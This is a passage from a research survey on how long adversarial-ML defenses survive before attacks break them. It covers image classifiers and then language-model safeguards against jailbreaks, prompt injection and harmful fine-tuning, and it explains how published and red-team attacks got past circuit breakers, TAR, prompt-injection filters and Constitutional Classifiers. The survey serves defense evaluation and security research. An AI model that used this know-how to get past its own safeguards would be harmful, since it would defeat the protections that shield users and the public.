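In every row, the component seemed to improve robustness until somebody attacked it properly. The adversarially trained network then did slightly worse with the component than without it. Its score without the component stayed the same.

To keep the fixed test in *RobustBench* reliable, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) admit only defenses that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimization while classifying. They argue that defenses that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules are sensible, but they exclude many of the designs that most need a careful attack, including Barrage of Random Transforms.

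An attack paper reports one date on which a defense failed, but a leaderboard records how many people tried to break it, when, and how much each of them gained, so a reader can see progress slowing down. The MNIST entries came from nine submitters, whereas Carlini was an author of four of the five batch studies described earlier, so this record depends much less on one person. The leaderboard still leaves out most unsuccessful attempts, because the organizers promised a place only to attacks that beat all the others and listed weaker ones only if they were of a new type.

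The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* let attackers and defenders compete in the same contest. Attackers could query individual models and design attacks against them, and defenders could respond. The organizers compared this to cryptography, where designers trust a cipher only after experts have tried to break it.

### Randomized smoothing and what its proof guarantees

A certified defense relies on a mathematical proof of robustness rather than a record of failed attacks. The most widely applicable kind is randomized smoothing, which works with almost any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the input can only slightly alter how many copies get each label, because the noise already spreads the copies over a wide area. If one label leads by a large margin, no small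 change can alter the result.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formula for how large a change the vote can withstand:

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius r is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No attack that changes the input by a Euclidean distance of less than 0.64 can alter the label.

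The example certificate offers less protection than it seems to. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by eight brightness steps produces a change with a Euclidean size of about 1.74. If every value changed by the same amount, the certificate would cover changes of just under three steps at most.

The certificate also depends on random samples, because the defender cannot compute the true vote shares and has to estimate them at some confidence level. If the allowed error rate is 0.1%, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong. Other certified defenses avoid sampling by calculating how every possible change could spread through each layer of the network, but they need far more computation and special training. One such network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% under attack, close to the 32.64% measured under actual attacks. But its accuracy on unaltered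 photographs is only 44.73%, about half that of Madry and colleagues' network.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a proof of this kind gives less security than users are likely to think, because it guarantees that the label stays the same near a given input but not that the label is right. They describe a classifier that gives every image the same label with 75% of the votes, so every image gets a certificate even though almost every label is wrong.

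### Do attacks on certified defenses count as breaks?

An attacker can exploit the fact that a certified label is stable but not necessarily correct. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a certificate with radius 0.64. The attacker makes a change of size 1.5, which is outside the guarantee, and gets an image that the classifier labels "dog" by a wide margin. This image gets its own certificate, so a system that accepts every certified label would accept "dog". The certificate gives no sign that anybody altered the image. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the search, because each one marks out an area that is not worth searching.

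| Attack | Within the certified claim? | Counts as a break? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or shifting the image | Usually not | No, unless the designers claimed to cover it |
| Moving the image beyond r, to a wrong label with its own certificate | No | No, although it defeats a system that trusts every certificate |
| Reading certificates to guide a search beyond r | No | No, but it makes attacks outside the guarantee cheaper |
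| Looking for inputs with a wrong certificate caused by sampling | Yes | Not if wrong certificates are as rare as stated |
| Changing the label within r through a rounding error or bug | Yes | Yes, for the released program |

Attacks beyond the certified size r are not breaks, because an attack must stay within the defense's own threat model to count as one. Cullen and colleagues accept the proofs that the label cannot change if the attacker stays within that size, but they object that real attackers have no reason to do so. That objection applies equally to adversarial training, whose claim also has limits, but users are less likely to mistake "44% under this attack" for a guarantee of safety.

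A certified defense can have a finite lifetime because its implementation can be flawed, even though better attacks don't invalidate its proof. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If someone used that rounding to change a label inside the certified radius, the released defense would have failed to provide its guarantee. The break date would apply to that program, and a corrected version would be a new defense based on the same theorem.

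### Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues published Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019. Before classifying an image, BaRT applies a random selection of changes in random order and at random strengths. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), it draws on ten groups of changes, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and conversion to grayscale. If it picked five of the ten groups for each image, there would already be 30,240 possible sequences, without counting the different strengths. An attacker who computes the gradient for one sequence therefore learns little about the gradient for the next.

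Raff and colleagues claimed that BaRT had 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. They had tested it with what seemed like the right attack, using EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to handle the transformations that have no usable derivative.

In July 2022, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reported that BaRT, a defense that applies random transformations to images, was less robust than its evaluation had suggested. The evaluation's attack used BPDA to approximate gradients, and the approximations were too poor for the attack to be effective. The paper's replacement attack used the exact gradients of the transformations. Two years later, Carlini found a similar fault in the evaluation of Sabre, another defense.

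BaRT had lasted between two and a half and three and a half years, depending on when in 2019 counting starts. A case list should record the July 2022 break as partial. In November 2022, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* still counted BaRT among the few defenses that resist attacks tailored to them, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. That is well below the 44% of Madry and colleagues' network, though the two tests may have used different limits, and Raff and colleagues had tested BaRT only on ImageNet.

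BaRT was probably harder than average to attack, since each attack step has to account for thousands of possible sequences of transforms. However, much of the reason it lasted so long seems to be that the original paper's evaluation looked adaptive, which gave others little reason to repeat it. *Beware the Black-Box* did test BaRT in June 2020, partly because earlier work had suggested that randomness is what most often defeats attacks without gradients. But it used black-box attacks, which could not reveal that the original white-box test was faulty.

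### AAA and the attacker who turns around

Chen, Huang and colleagues published *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA) in May 2022. It protects a model that outsiders can only query. In many attacks on such models, the attacker tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The attacker tries a small random change to the input and keeps it only if the margin falls. Once the margin drops below zero, the model gives a wrong label.

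AAA leaves the label alone and falsifies the margin. Its linear version replaces the true margin m with

shown margin = 2·⌊m/τ⌋·τ + τ − m

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and τ is a constant. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who makes progress from 5 to 4 sees the margin rise from 1 to 2 and throws the change away.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports that a reviewer's feedback exposed the flaw in this version. An attacker who knows about AAA can keep the changes that make the shown margin rise. AAA's designers then proposed a version based on a sine curve, in which the shown margin moves with the true one in some ranges and against it in others, so neither raising nor lowering the shown margin works everywhere.

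Fu and colleagues broke the sine version with an attack that alternates between the two strategies. The attack lowers the shown margin until it has made no progress for a set number of tries, then raises the margin until it gets stuck again. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undisturbed models classified correctly, allowing up to 2,500 queries per photograph and changes of at most 0.05 to each pixel.

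| Model | No defense, ordinary attack | AAA-linear, ordinary to alternating attack | AAA-sine, ordinary to alternating attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 73.4% to 22.2% | 52.4% to 36.8% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 79.9% to 17.5% | 61.7% to 41.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.9% to 40.6% | 70.5% to 56.3% |

The sine version lost between a fifth and a third of its accuracy, so the break was partial. The break came in February 2026, about 45 months after the original preprint. The linear version lost far more, and its weakness was known earlier, but Fu and colleagues do not say when the reviewer gave their feedback.

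AAA was not hard to break. The attack adds a counter and a switch to an existing program, and the reviewer had already pointed out half of the idea. A likely reason for the delay is that, as Fu and colleagues write, adaptive attacks in black-box settings remain largely unexplored. The experts who broke dozens of white-box defenses had done little work on black-box ones, so nearly all of AAA's 45 months were spent waiting for someone to attempt the attack.

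### Defenses that nobody is known to have attacked seriously

A search for breaks would have found none for BaRT before 2022 or for AAA before 2026, so both defenses might have seemed durable. Many published defenses are still in that position. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness when they launched RobustBench. Not all of them propose a defense, but the five large re-evaluations between 2017 and 2022 covered only 43 defenses. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* calls testing every new defense infeasible because researchers keep producing more.

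A high rank on a leaderboard does not show that a defense has withstood attacks adapted to it either. For most networks on RobustBench, including the top one, the best known accuracy is the AutoAttack result, because either nobody has tried an adapted attack or nobody has reported one that lowered it further. Researchers have made many attempts to break adversarial training as a method, but the network that reached 73.71% does not have a long record of such attempts.

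Early evidence for a defense can be thin, as it is for the Dashed Line Defense, Fu and colleagues' own replacement for AAA. The defense shows the attacker a margin that jumps between two branches, one that follows the true margin and one that reverses it, so the attacker can't rely for long on either trusting the margin or assuming it is reversed. Fu and colleagues tested four attack strategies on it. The most successful, which sometimes deliberately accepts a worse image to avoid getting stuck, left RegNet-Y with 66.3% accuracy. But this strategy is a poor test of the defense, because it also left RegNet-Y with 61.5% accuracy when there was no defense, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary attack.

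They also prove a limit on the ordinary attack's chance of success, even with unlimited queries. This proof covers only one search procedure, while the proof for randomized smoothing covers every change to the input below a stated size. The attacker who defeated AAA did so by changing the search procedure.

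## Defenses of language models

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. A model that follows them may leak its user's data or send messages the user never asked for.

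Researchers have published defenses for language models since at least 2023, and others have broken many of them within two years. Their lifetimes are harder to measure than those of image defenses because people often disagree about what counts as a break.

### Why a break is harder to define

A cap of eight brightness steps makes sense for images because a change too small to see should not alter the label, but text has no natural equivalent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a model should never produce harmful text, whatever the input, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some inputs still have to be ruled out, such as a request to repeat harmful text the user has just typed, because the user learns nothing from the answer. There is no agreed rule for separating such trivial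 cases from real attacks.

Whether an attack succeeded is also a matter of judgment. An image label is right or wrong, but somebody has to decide whether a chemistry answer is detailed enough to be dangerous. Researchers usually leave this decision to another language model, called a judge. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compared judges with human raters and found that judges could overstate an attack's success rate by up to 213%, which would make a true rate of 20% appear as nearly 63%.

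Judges can also make a defense look better than it is. If a defense filters a model's answers with the same program that later serves as the judge, it blocks every answer the judge would have counted against it. The defense then gets a perfect score even if it lets through harmful answers that the program misses.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested one safeguard with an attack that has 96 possible settings. On one benchmark, a single random setting worked for 4% of requests, 20 random settings worked for 49%, and at least one of the 96 settings worked for 96%.

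Defenses in deployed systems are also hard to date, because companies often patch them as soon as somebody reports an attack, and may not announce the change. An unannounced update has no publication date, and outsiders can no longer test the old version. Jailbreak researchers also lack a common minimum test like AutoAttack, which image researchers have.

Experts who examine a reported jailbreak can disagree about whether it was one. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reportedly because of a jailbreak. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that the security researcher Katie Moussouris concluded that no jailbreak had occurred. She says she was the only outside expert to read the underlying report. Anthropic described the case as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

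Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers disagree and consider jailbreaks a simpler problem than adversarial images. An image classifier has to choose the right label in every context, whereas a language model only has to avoid one kind of behavior. That may make the goal easier to state, but someone still has to decide which answers are harmful.

### Twelve defenses broken in October 2025

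*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is a batch re-evaluation of twelve language-model defenses, published in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques, so the result is not a failure rate for language-model defenses in general. They used four kinds of search:

- gradient-based search
- reinforcement learning, which trained a language model to write better attacks
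- evolutionary search, in which a language model revised earlier attempts
- a contest in which more than 500 people attacked 40 combinations of defenses, models and tasks for $20,000 in prizes

For each defense, the researchers ran only the searches they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

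"By" again marks the latest possible publication date, and the ages are in calendar months.

| Defense | What it does | First public version | Attack success | Age at the October 2025 break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | February 2024 | 100% | 20 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | March 2024 | Over 95% | 19 |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | June 2024 | 100% | 16 |
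| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | By October 2024 | Over 95% | At least 12 |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automatic search | By November 2024 | 96% to 98% | At least 11 |
| Protect AI detector | Filters suspicious text | By December 2024 | Over 90% | At least 10 |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | By May 2025 | Over 90% | At least 5 |
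| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | By May 2025 | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | At least 5 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | July 2025 | 96% | 3 |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | By July 2025 | 71% | At least 3 |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | By July 2025 | 76% to 95% | At least 3 |
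| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text (a Google product) | By October 2025 | Over 90% | Unknown |

PIGuard was only partly broken, since the filter still stopped 29% of attacks. Data Sentinel gave no protection despite its seemingly low figure, because a model with no defense did about equally well on the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages between defenses, because they tested most of them on the benchmarks from their original papers. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, which reduces the risk that a faulty judge inflated the results.

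The original tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general attack programs with small computing budgets. Fixed lists can be very misleading. The ready-made attacks in one benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but a search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and circuit breakers failed for a related reason. Their designers trained the models on attack examples prepared in advance, whereas Madry and colleagues' adversarial training generates new attacks during training.

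In some of these tests, the attacker had more information than a real attacker might. The automated attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score, which a company could keep private. But participants in the human contest got hundreds of attacks past the filters with only limited feedback.

MELON depends on the attacker not knowing what the model is asked to do in its second run. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with full information. Carlini and colleagues' rule is that a defense should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret, so the 95% figure is the relevant one, though 76% would also be a substantial break.

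All twelve defenses share a break date, so their ages on that date are no more reliable as lifetimes than those in the image batches. Circuit breakers had clearly been broken before then. Some of the prompt-injection defenses may have been too, because Nasr and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues titled *Adaptive attacks break defenses against indirect prompt injection attacks on LLM agents*.

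### Circuit breakers: one month or sixteen

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024) retrains a model to redirect its internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. The paper tests this defense against ordinary text jailbreaks and against a much more powerful attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model converts text into before processing it. An attacker with access to the model can choose these numbers directly, including combinations that no text would produce. The paper reported that embedding attacks succeeded only 15.7% of the time against one protected model and 9.6% against another.

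In July 2024, Schwinn's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* raised the success rate of attacks on circuit breakers to 100% with a few simple changes to an existing embedding attack. Schwinn concedes the result might not carry over to realistic misuse, since users of a commercial chatbot can send only text. But the original circuit breakers paper had claimed robustness against embedding attacks, so the attack was within the defense's threat model.

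Circuit breakers need two entries in a case list because their two claims failed at different times. The claim about embedding attacks lasted about one month, while the one about text jailbreaks lasted at most sixteen months, until Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% success with text alone. Someone who knew only the later study would record sixteen months for the whole defense, although its strongest published result had failed within weeks.

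### Tamper-resistant safeguards

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. An attacker can then fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), published in August 2024 by Tamirisa and colleagues, proposed a defense called TAR against this kind of attack. It looks for weights θ that make the following sum small:

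average over simulated attacks a of [ H(a(θ)) ] + λ · R(θ)

Here a(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them for several steps, and H measures how readily the resulting model gives harmful answers. R measures how far the defense has changed the model's ordinary behavior, and λ sets how much R counts. TAR trains the model against changes to its weights, much as adversarial training does against changes to its inputs, and it is also vulnerable to kinds of attack that were missing from the training.

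A defense against fine-tuning is harder to test than an image classifier, because the attacker can change both the input and the model. Rando and colleagues also point out that a model has far more weights to search than an image has pixels. A failed fine-tuning attack is therefore weak evidence that no successful one exists.

TAR lasted about four months before it was publicly broken. Tamirisa and colleagues had described it as the first method to withstand their tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a re-evaluation of this type of defense led by Qi, appeared on 10 December 2024. According to Rando and colleagues, it broke many recently proposed defenses by combining changes to the input with changes to the weights. Qi and colleagues concluded that even evaluating these safeguards is extremely difficult, and that evaluations can easily make them look more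 durable than they are. They recommended limiting claims to narrow, clearly stated threat models.

Kuo and colleagues revisited TAR in May 2026, together with SEAM, a 2025 safeguard meant to make a model useless if somebody fine-tunes it for harm. They trained their own copies of both and tested them with two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The table shows how often the more effective attack, which edits the weights directly, succeeded on a model with eight billion weights. The unprotected model had only its normal training to refuse harmful requests.

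| Benchmark | Unprotected model, attacked | TAR, no attack | TAR, attacked | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85% | 5% | 26% | 2% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 97% | 4% | 62% | 0% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 97% | 29% | 33% | 1% | 93% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three benchmarks. TAR did better, and on BeaverTails the attack succeeded less than a third as often as on the unprotected model. But another table in the same paper lists TAR's result as 77% instead of 33% on what should be the same HarmBench test, and as 68% instead of 62% on AdvBench.

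Whether these attacks count as breaks depends on how broadly one reads the original claims. TAR's threat model excludes jailbreaks that change only the input, such as the weaker of the two attacks. The stronger one does tamper with the weights, but without the fine-tuning that TAR trains models to resist. Kuo and colleagues argue that anyone who has downloaded a model would probably try these low-effort attacks first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, similarly objects to testing safeguards mainly against fine-tuning.

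Either way, TAR's break date stays at December 2024. If the 2026 study were the only known attack, TAR would seem to have lasted 21 months.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their public trial

Constitutional Classifiers are separate programs that check what users send to Claude and what it answers, and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* appeared in January 2025, and a public trial of the system ran from 3 to 10 February.

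An earlier prototype had survived a two-month test. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, which in that test meant one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The version Anthropic put on public trial was cheaper and refused fewer harmless requests.

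The trial asked participants to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It published these results on 13 February, ten days after the trial opened.

The result depends heavily on the choice of a universal jailbreak as the standard for success. Willison (2025) objected while the trial was still running that a method which worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. By that looser standard, the system failed quickly and often. All 339 participants Anthropic counted got past the first question, though only four got past the eighth. Anthropic says it chose its standard because a method that works on many questions is the most likely to enable real harm.

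The dating rule does not fit this trial well either, because Anthropic described the successful strategies too generally for an outsider to repeat them. But the company had no incentive to exaggerate its own system's failure, so its confirmation is good evidence that a break occurred.

The five days here are also not directly comparable to the months that most published defenses stood, because participants were working on the system for nearly all of that time. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week, roughly as much as one person working 40 hours a week for 92 weeks. Anthropic offered prizes from the third day.

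Anthropic argues that the trial was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, whereas in normal use it could have patched them. The grader made mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that correcting them would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

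### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes a replacement. A program that needs little computation first monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. The stronger classifier reads the question and answer together, which makes it harder to hide harmful content with code words. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

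The next month, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did the work, so the result is independent of Anthropic. The attack also got past OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. If the researchers attacked the successor system, it had lasted about a month. The first generation had already failed in the public trial, so an attack on it would add little to what is known about how long it lasted.

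*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) is clearer about which version of the classifier was tested. It used the same attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology questions, then ran the resulting conversations through Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, which, like the January system, reads questions and answers together. The classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of the conversations. The new type of classifier had therefore failed within about four months of the paper that described it, at least on this small set of questions.

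Anthropic had found that jailbreaks often made its models less capable, so an attacker who got past the classifiers might have received poor instructions. On a test of advanced science questions, some jailbreaks had cut a model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. In the May 2026 tests, the attack reduced the models' performance by less than 5%.

Anthropic has also received private reports of universal jailbreaks. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company says that testers from the British institute and its US counterpart found such attacks and that it used them to improve its defenses. Without dates for these discoveries, readers cannot tell how long each version of the classifiers held.

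## How much work a break takes and what tools changed

The time to break a defense is the wait before someone makes a serious attempt plus the time the attempt takes. Publication dates give only the total, but a few attackers have recorded how long they worked. For image defenses, nearly all of the total is waiting.

### The honeypot defense

Shan and colleagues released the honeypot defense as a preprint in 2019 and were due to present it at CCS in late 2020. The defender trains a backdoor into the network as a trap, so that adding a certain pattern Δ to any image produces a predictable wrong label. An attacker who searches for a small change that causes a misclassification should tend to find this backdoor, and the resulting images should then activate the network in much the same way as images containing Δ.

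The detector looks for that activity. Let h(x) be the network's internal activations for an image x, and let φ, the signature, be the average of h(x + Δ) over many images. The detector computes

sim(h(x), φ) = h(x)·φ / (‖h(x)‖ · ‖φ‖)

which equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It rejects the image if the result is above a threshold.

Shan and colleagues claimed that the detector worked against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, even if the attacker knew everything about it. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which could make changes 6.3 times as large.

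Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, started with the simplest adaptive attack, which looks for a change δ that maximizes

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · sim(h(x + δ), φ)

The first term rewards a wrong label, and the second penalizes resemblance to the signature. Carlini found by trial that λ = 5 was too small and λ = 10 too large. With λ = 8, the attack lowered the AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula and failed, and Carlini could not explain why.

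With a fixed λ, the attack may keep strengthening the wrong label when it only needs to make the image harder to detect. Carlini's second attack therefore alternated between the two goals. While the network mislabeled the image, each step only reduced the image's resemblance to the signature. Whenever the label became correct again, the attack took a step towards a wrong label, leaving out the part of the step that would have made the image easier to detect. This reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02. The detector caught none of the adversarial images at a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of ordinary ones.

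The attacker does not need to know the signature φ. The defense relies on the activations of ordinary adversarial examples resembling φ, so an attacker can make some of these examples, average their activations and use the average in place of φ.

The attack took 2.5 hours from the first look at the code to the final result, and Carlini recorded every keystroke. He writes that this is "not an atypical amount of time" and that the attacks on the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study took a similar amount of time.

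He posted the recording on 15 September 2020. Depending on when in 2019 the count starts, the defense had been public for between 259 and 623 days, so the share of that time spent on the attack was

2.5 hours / (24 × 259 hours) = 0.04%, or 2.5 hours / (24 × 623 hours) = 0.02%

If we count only 40-hour working weeks, the share rises to between 0.07% and 0.17%. The recording leaves out the time Carlini spent reading the paper and writing up the result, and Shan and colleagues saved him some work by giving him their code early. Even if these tasks had added a full working week, the attack would have taken less than 1% of the elapsed time.

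Carlini calls the break partial because it covers only the baseline version. Shan and colleagues added randomness and extra layers to the detector before the conference, so they must have known about the attack for some time before it became public. Carlini did not test the revised version, which counts as a new defense, and left open whether a stronger attack would defeat it.

### Two months for thirteen defenses

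The study that broke thirteen defenses in 2020 took four researchers two months. If all four had worked on nothing else, that would be about 1,390 hours, or 107 hours per defense. At 2.5 hours each, the attacks would have taken only about 33 of those hours. The researchers presumably spent the rest choosing the defenses, checking the results with the defenses' authors, writing the paper and doing other jobs. Publishing a convincing break therefore takes far more work than the attack alone.

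The two months also set a minimum on how long each defense was public before the team started work. The team can hardly have started before mid-December 2019, when the oldest defense had already been public for 22 of the 24 months it lasted. The median defense lasted nine months, and at least seven of those passed before the work began.

Neither a defense's creators nor outside researchers have much reason to break it quickly, so a defense that an expert could break in an afternoon may go unbroken for a year. Carlini points out that researchers who have spent six months building a defense gain nothing by breaking it, because they could not publish the negative result. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that the field typically does not count breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so researchers who write attack papers tend to look for new kinds of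 failure that affect many defenses.

Recorded working times are biased because they come from attacks that succeeded, and researchers seldom publish the hours they spend on failed attempts. The 2.5-hour figure may be typical of defenses that broke, but it doesn't apply to adversarial training, which many people have spent years trying to break.

### Expert hours against language models

UK AISI's tests of language models measure working time more directly, because its experts start on a system when they get access to it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gives times that match this ratio, about 10 minutes at the start of the six months and 7 hours at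 the end. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

The effort also varies within a single model, depending on the request. Davies says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes improved resistance to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. Across the models his team tested, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

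UK AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 shows no second edition of the report. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, gives a later figure of about six hours for the team to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. The six-hour and 7-hour figures may concern different kinds of request, so they cannot show whether the work has become easier. The article also describes testers using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, so an hour of expert time can now include a lot of machine work.

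FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort in dollars. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It reported that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. The search combined only publicly documented techniques, though, and AISI's experience suggests that a dedicated expert would get further.

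Human judgment still helped in FAR.AI's tests. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. If each combination counts at most once, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks on Grok. For Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%.

### What the older tools took over

Carlini, Rando and colleagues divide an attack on an image defense into four tasks. The attacker first gets the defense running so that it takes an image and outputs probabilities, then makes a version with a usable gradient. Next, the attacker takes a single gradient step to check that the direction helps, and finally runs a full attack with many steps. Most tools developed before 2023 help with the last two tasks.

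| Tool | Work it removed | Work it left |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) | Designing a new objective for overconfident networks | Finding a usable gradient |
| Shared libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox (from 2016) | Writing standard attacks from scratch | Connecting them correctly to the defense |
| Projected gradient descent (2017) | Finding a strong default attack for a fixed limit | Choosing the step size, number of steps and restarts |
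| BPDA and EOT (2018) | Inventing a way around each non-differentiable or random component | Spotting the component and choosing a good approximation |
| AutoAttack (2020) | Choosing a loss and tuning the step size | Handling components that hide or distort the gradient |
| Automatically built attack ensembles (2022) | Choosing which attacks to combine | Inventing an attack that is not in the pool |

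The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t. In its basic form, it minimizes

size(δ) + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , 0 )

where z are the network's raw scores and c is a constant that the program finds by trial. The second term falls to zero once t has the highest score. Because the attack uses scores instead of probabilities, it avoids the vanishing gradient that had protected defensive distillation. Researchers could then run the same attack on other overconfident networks without first working out why an older one had failed.

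PGD is simpler to use for testing most defense claims because it searches within a fixed limit on how much the input can change, and most claims specify that limit. But its settings matter. Adversarial logit pairing seemed robust because its designers ran PGD for too few steps.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. Its gradient attacks start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of them maximizes a loss that divides the gap between the top scores by a second gap:

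loss = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the true label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true label scores 10 and the next two labels score 4 and 0, the loss is −6/10 = −0.6. If all the scores are 100 times larger, the loss is still −600/1,000 = −0.6, so a network can't defeat this loss just by being very confident.

AutoAttack also includes an attack that looks for the nearest misclassified image and the gradient-free Square Attack. The suite lowered the reported accuracy of almost every model that Croce and Hein tested, usually by a little. Where the drops were larger, it broke the defenses without anyone designing an attack specifically for them.

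Using a tool can also make researchers wrongly believe they have tested a defense properly. Sabre's designers used BPDA on a filter that did not need it, and no attack library would have warned them to remove it.

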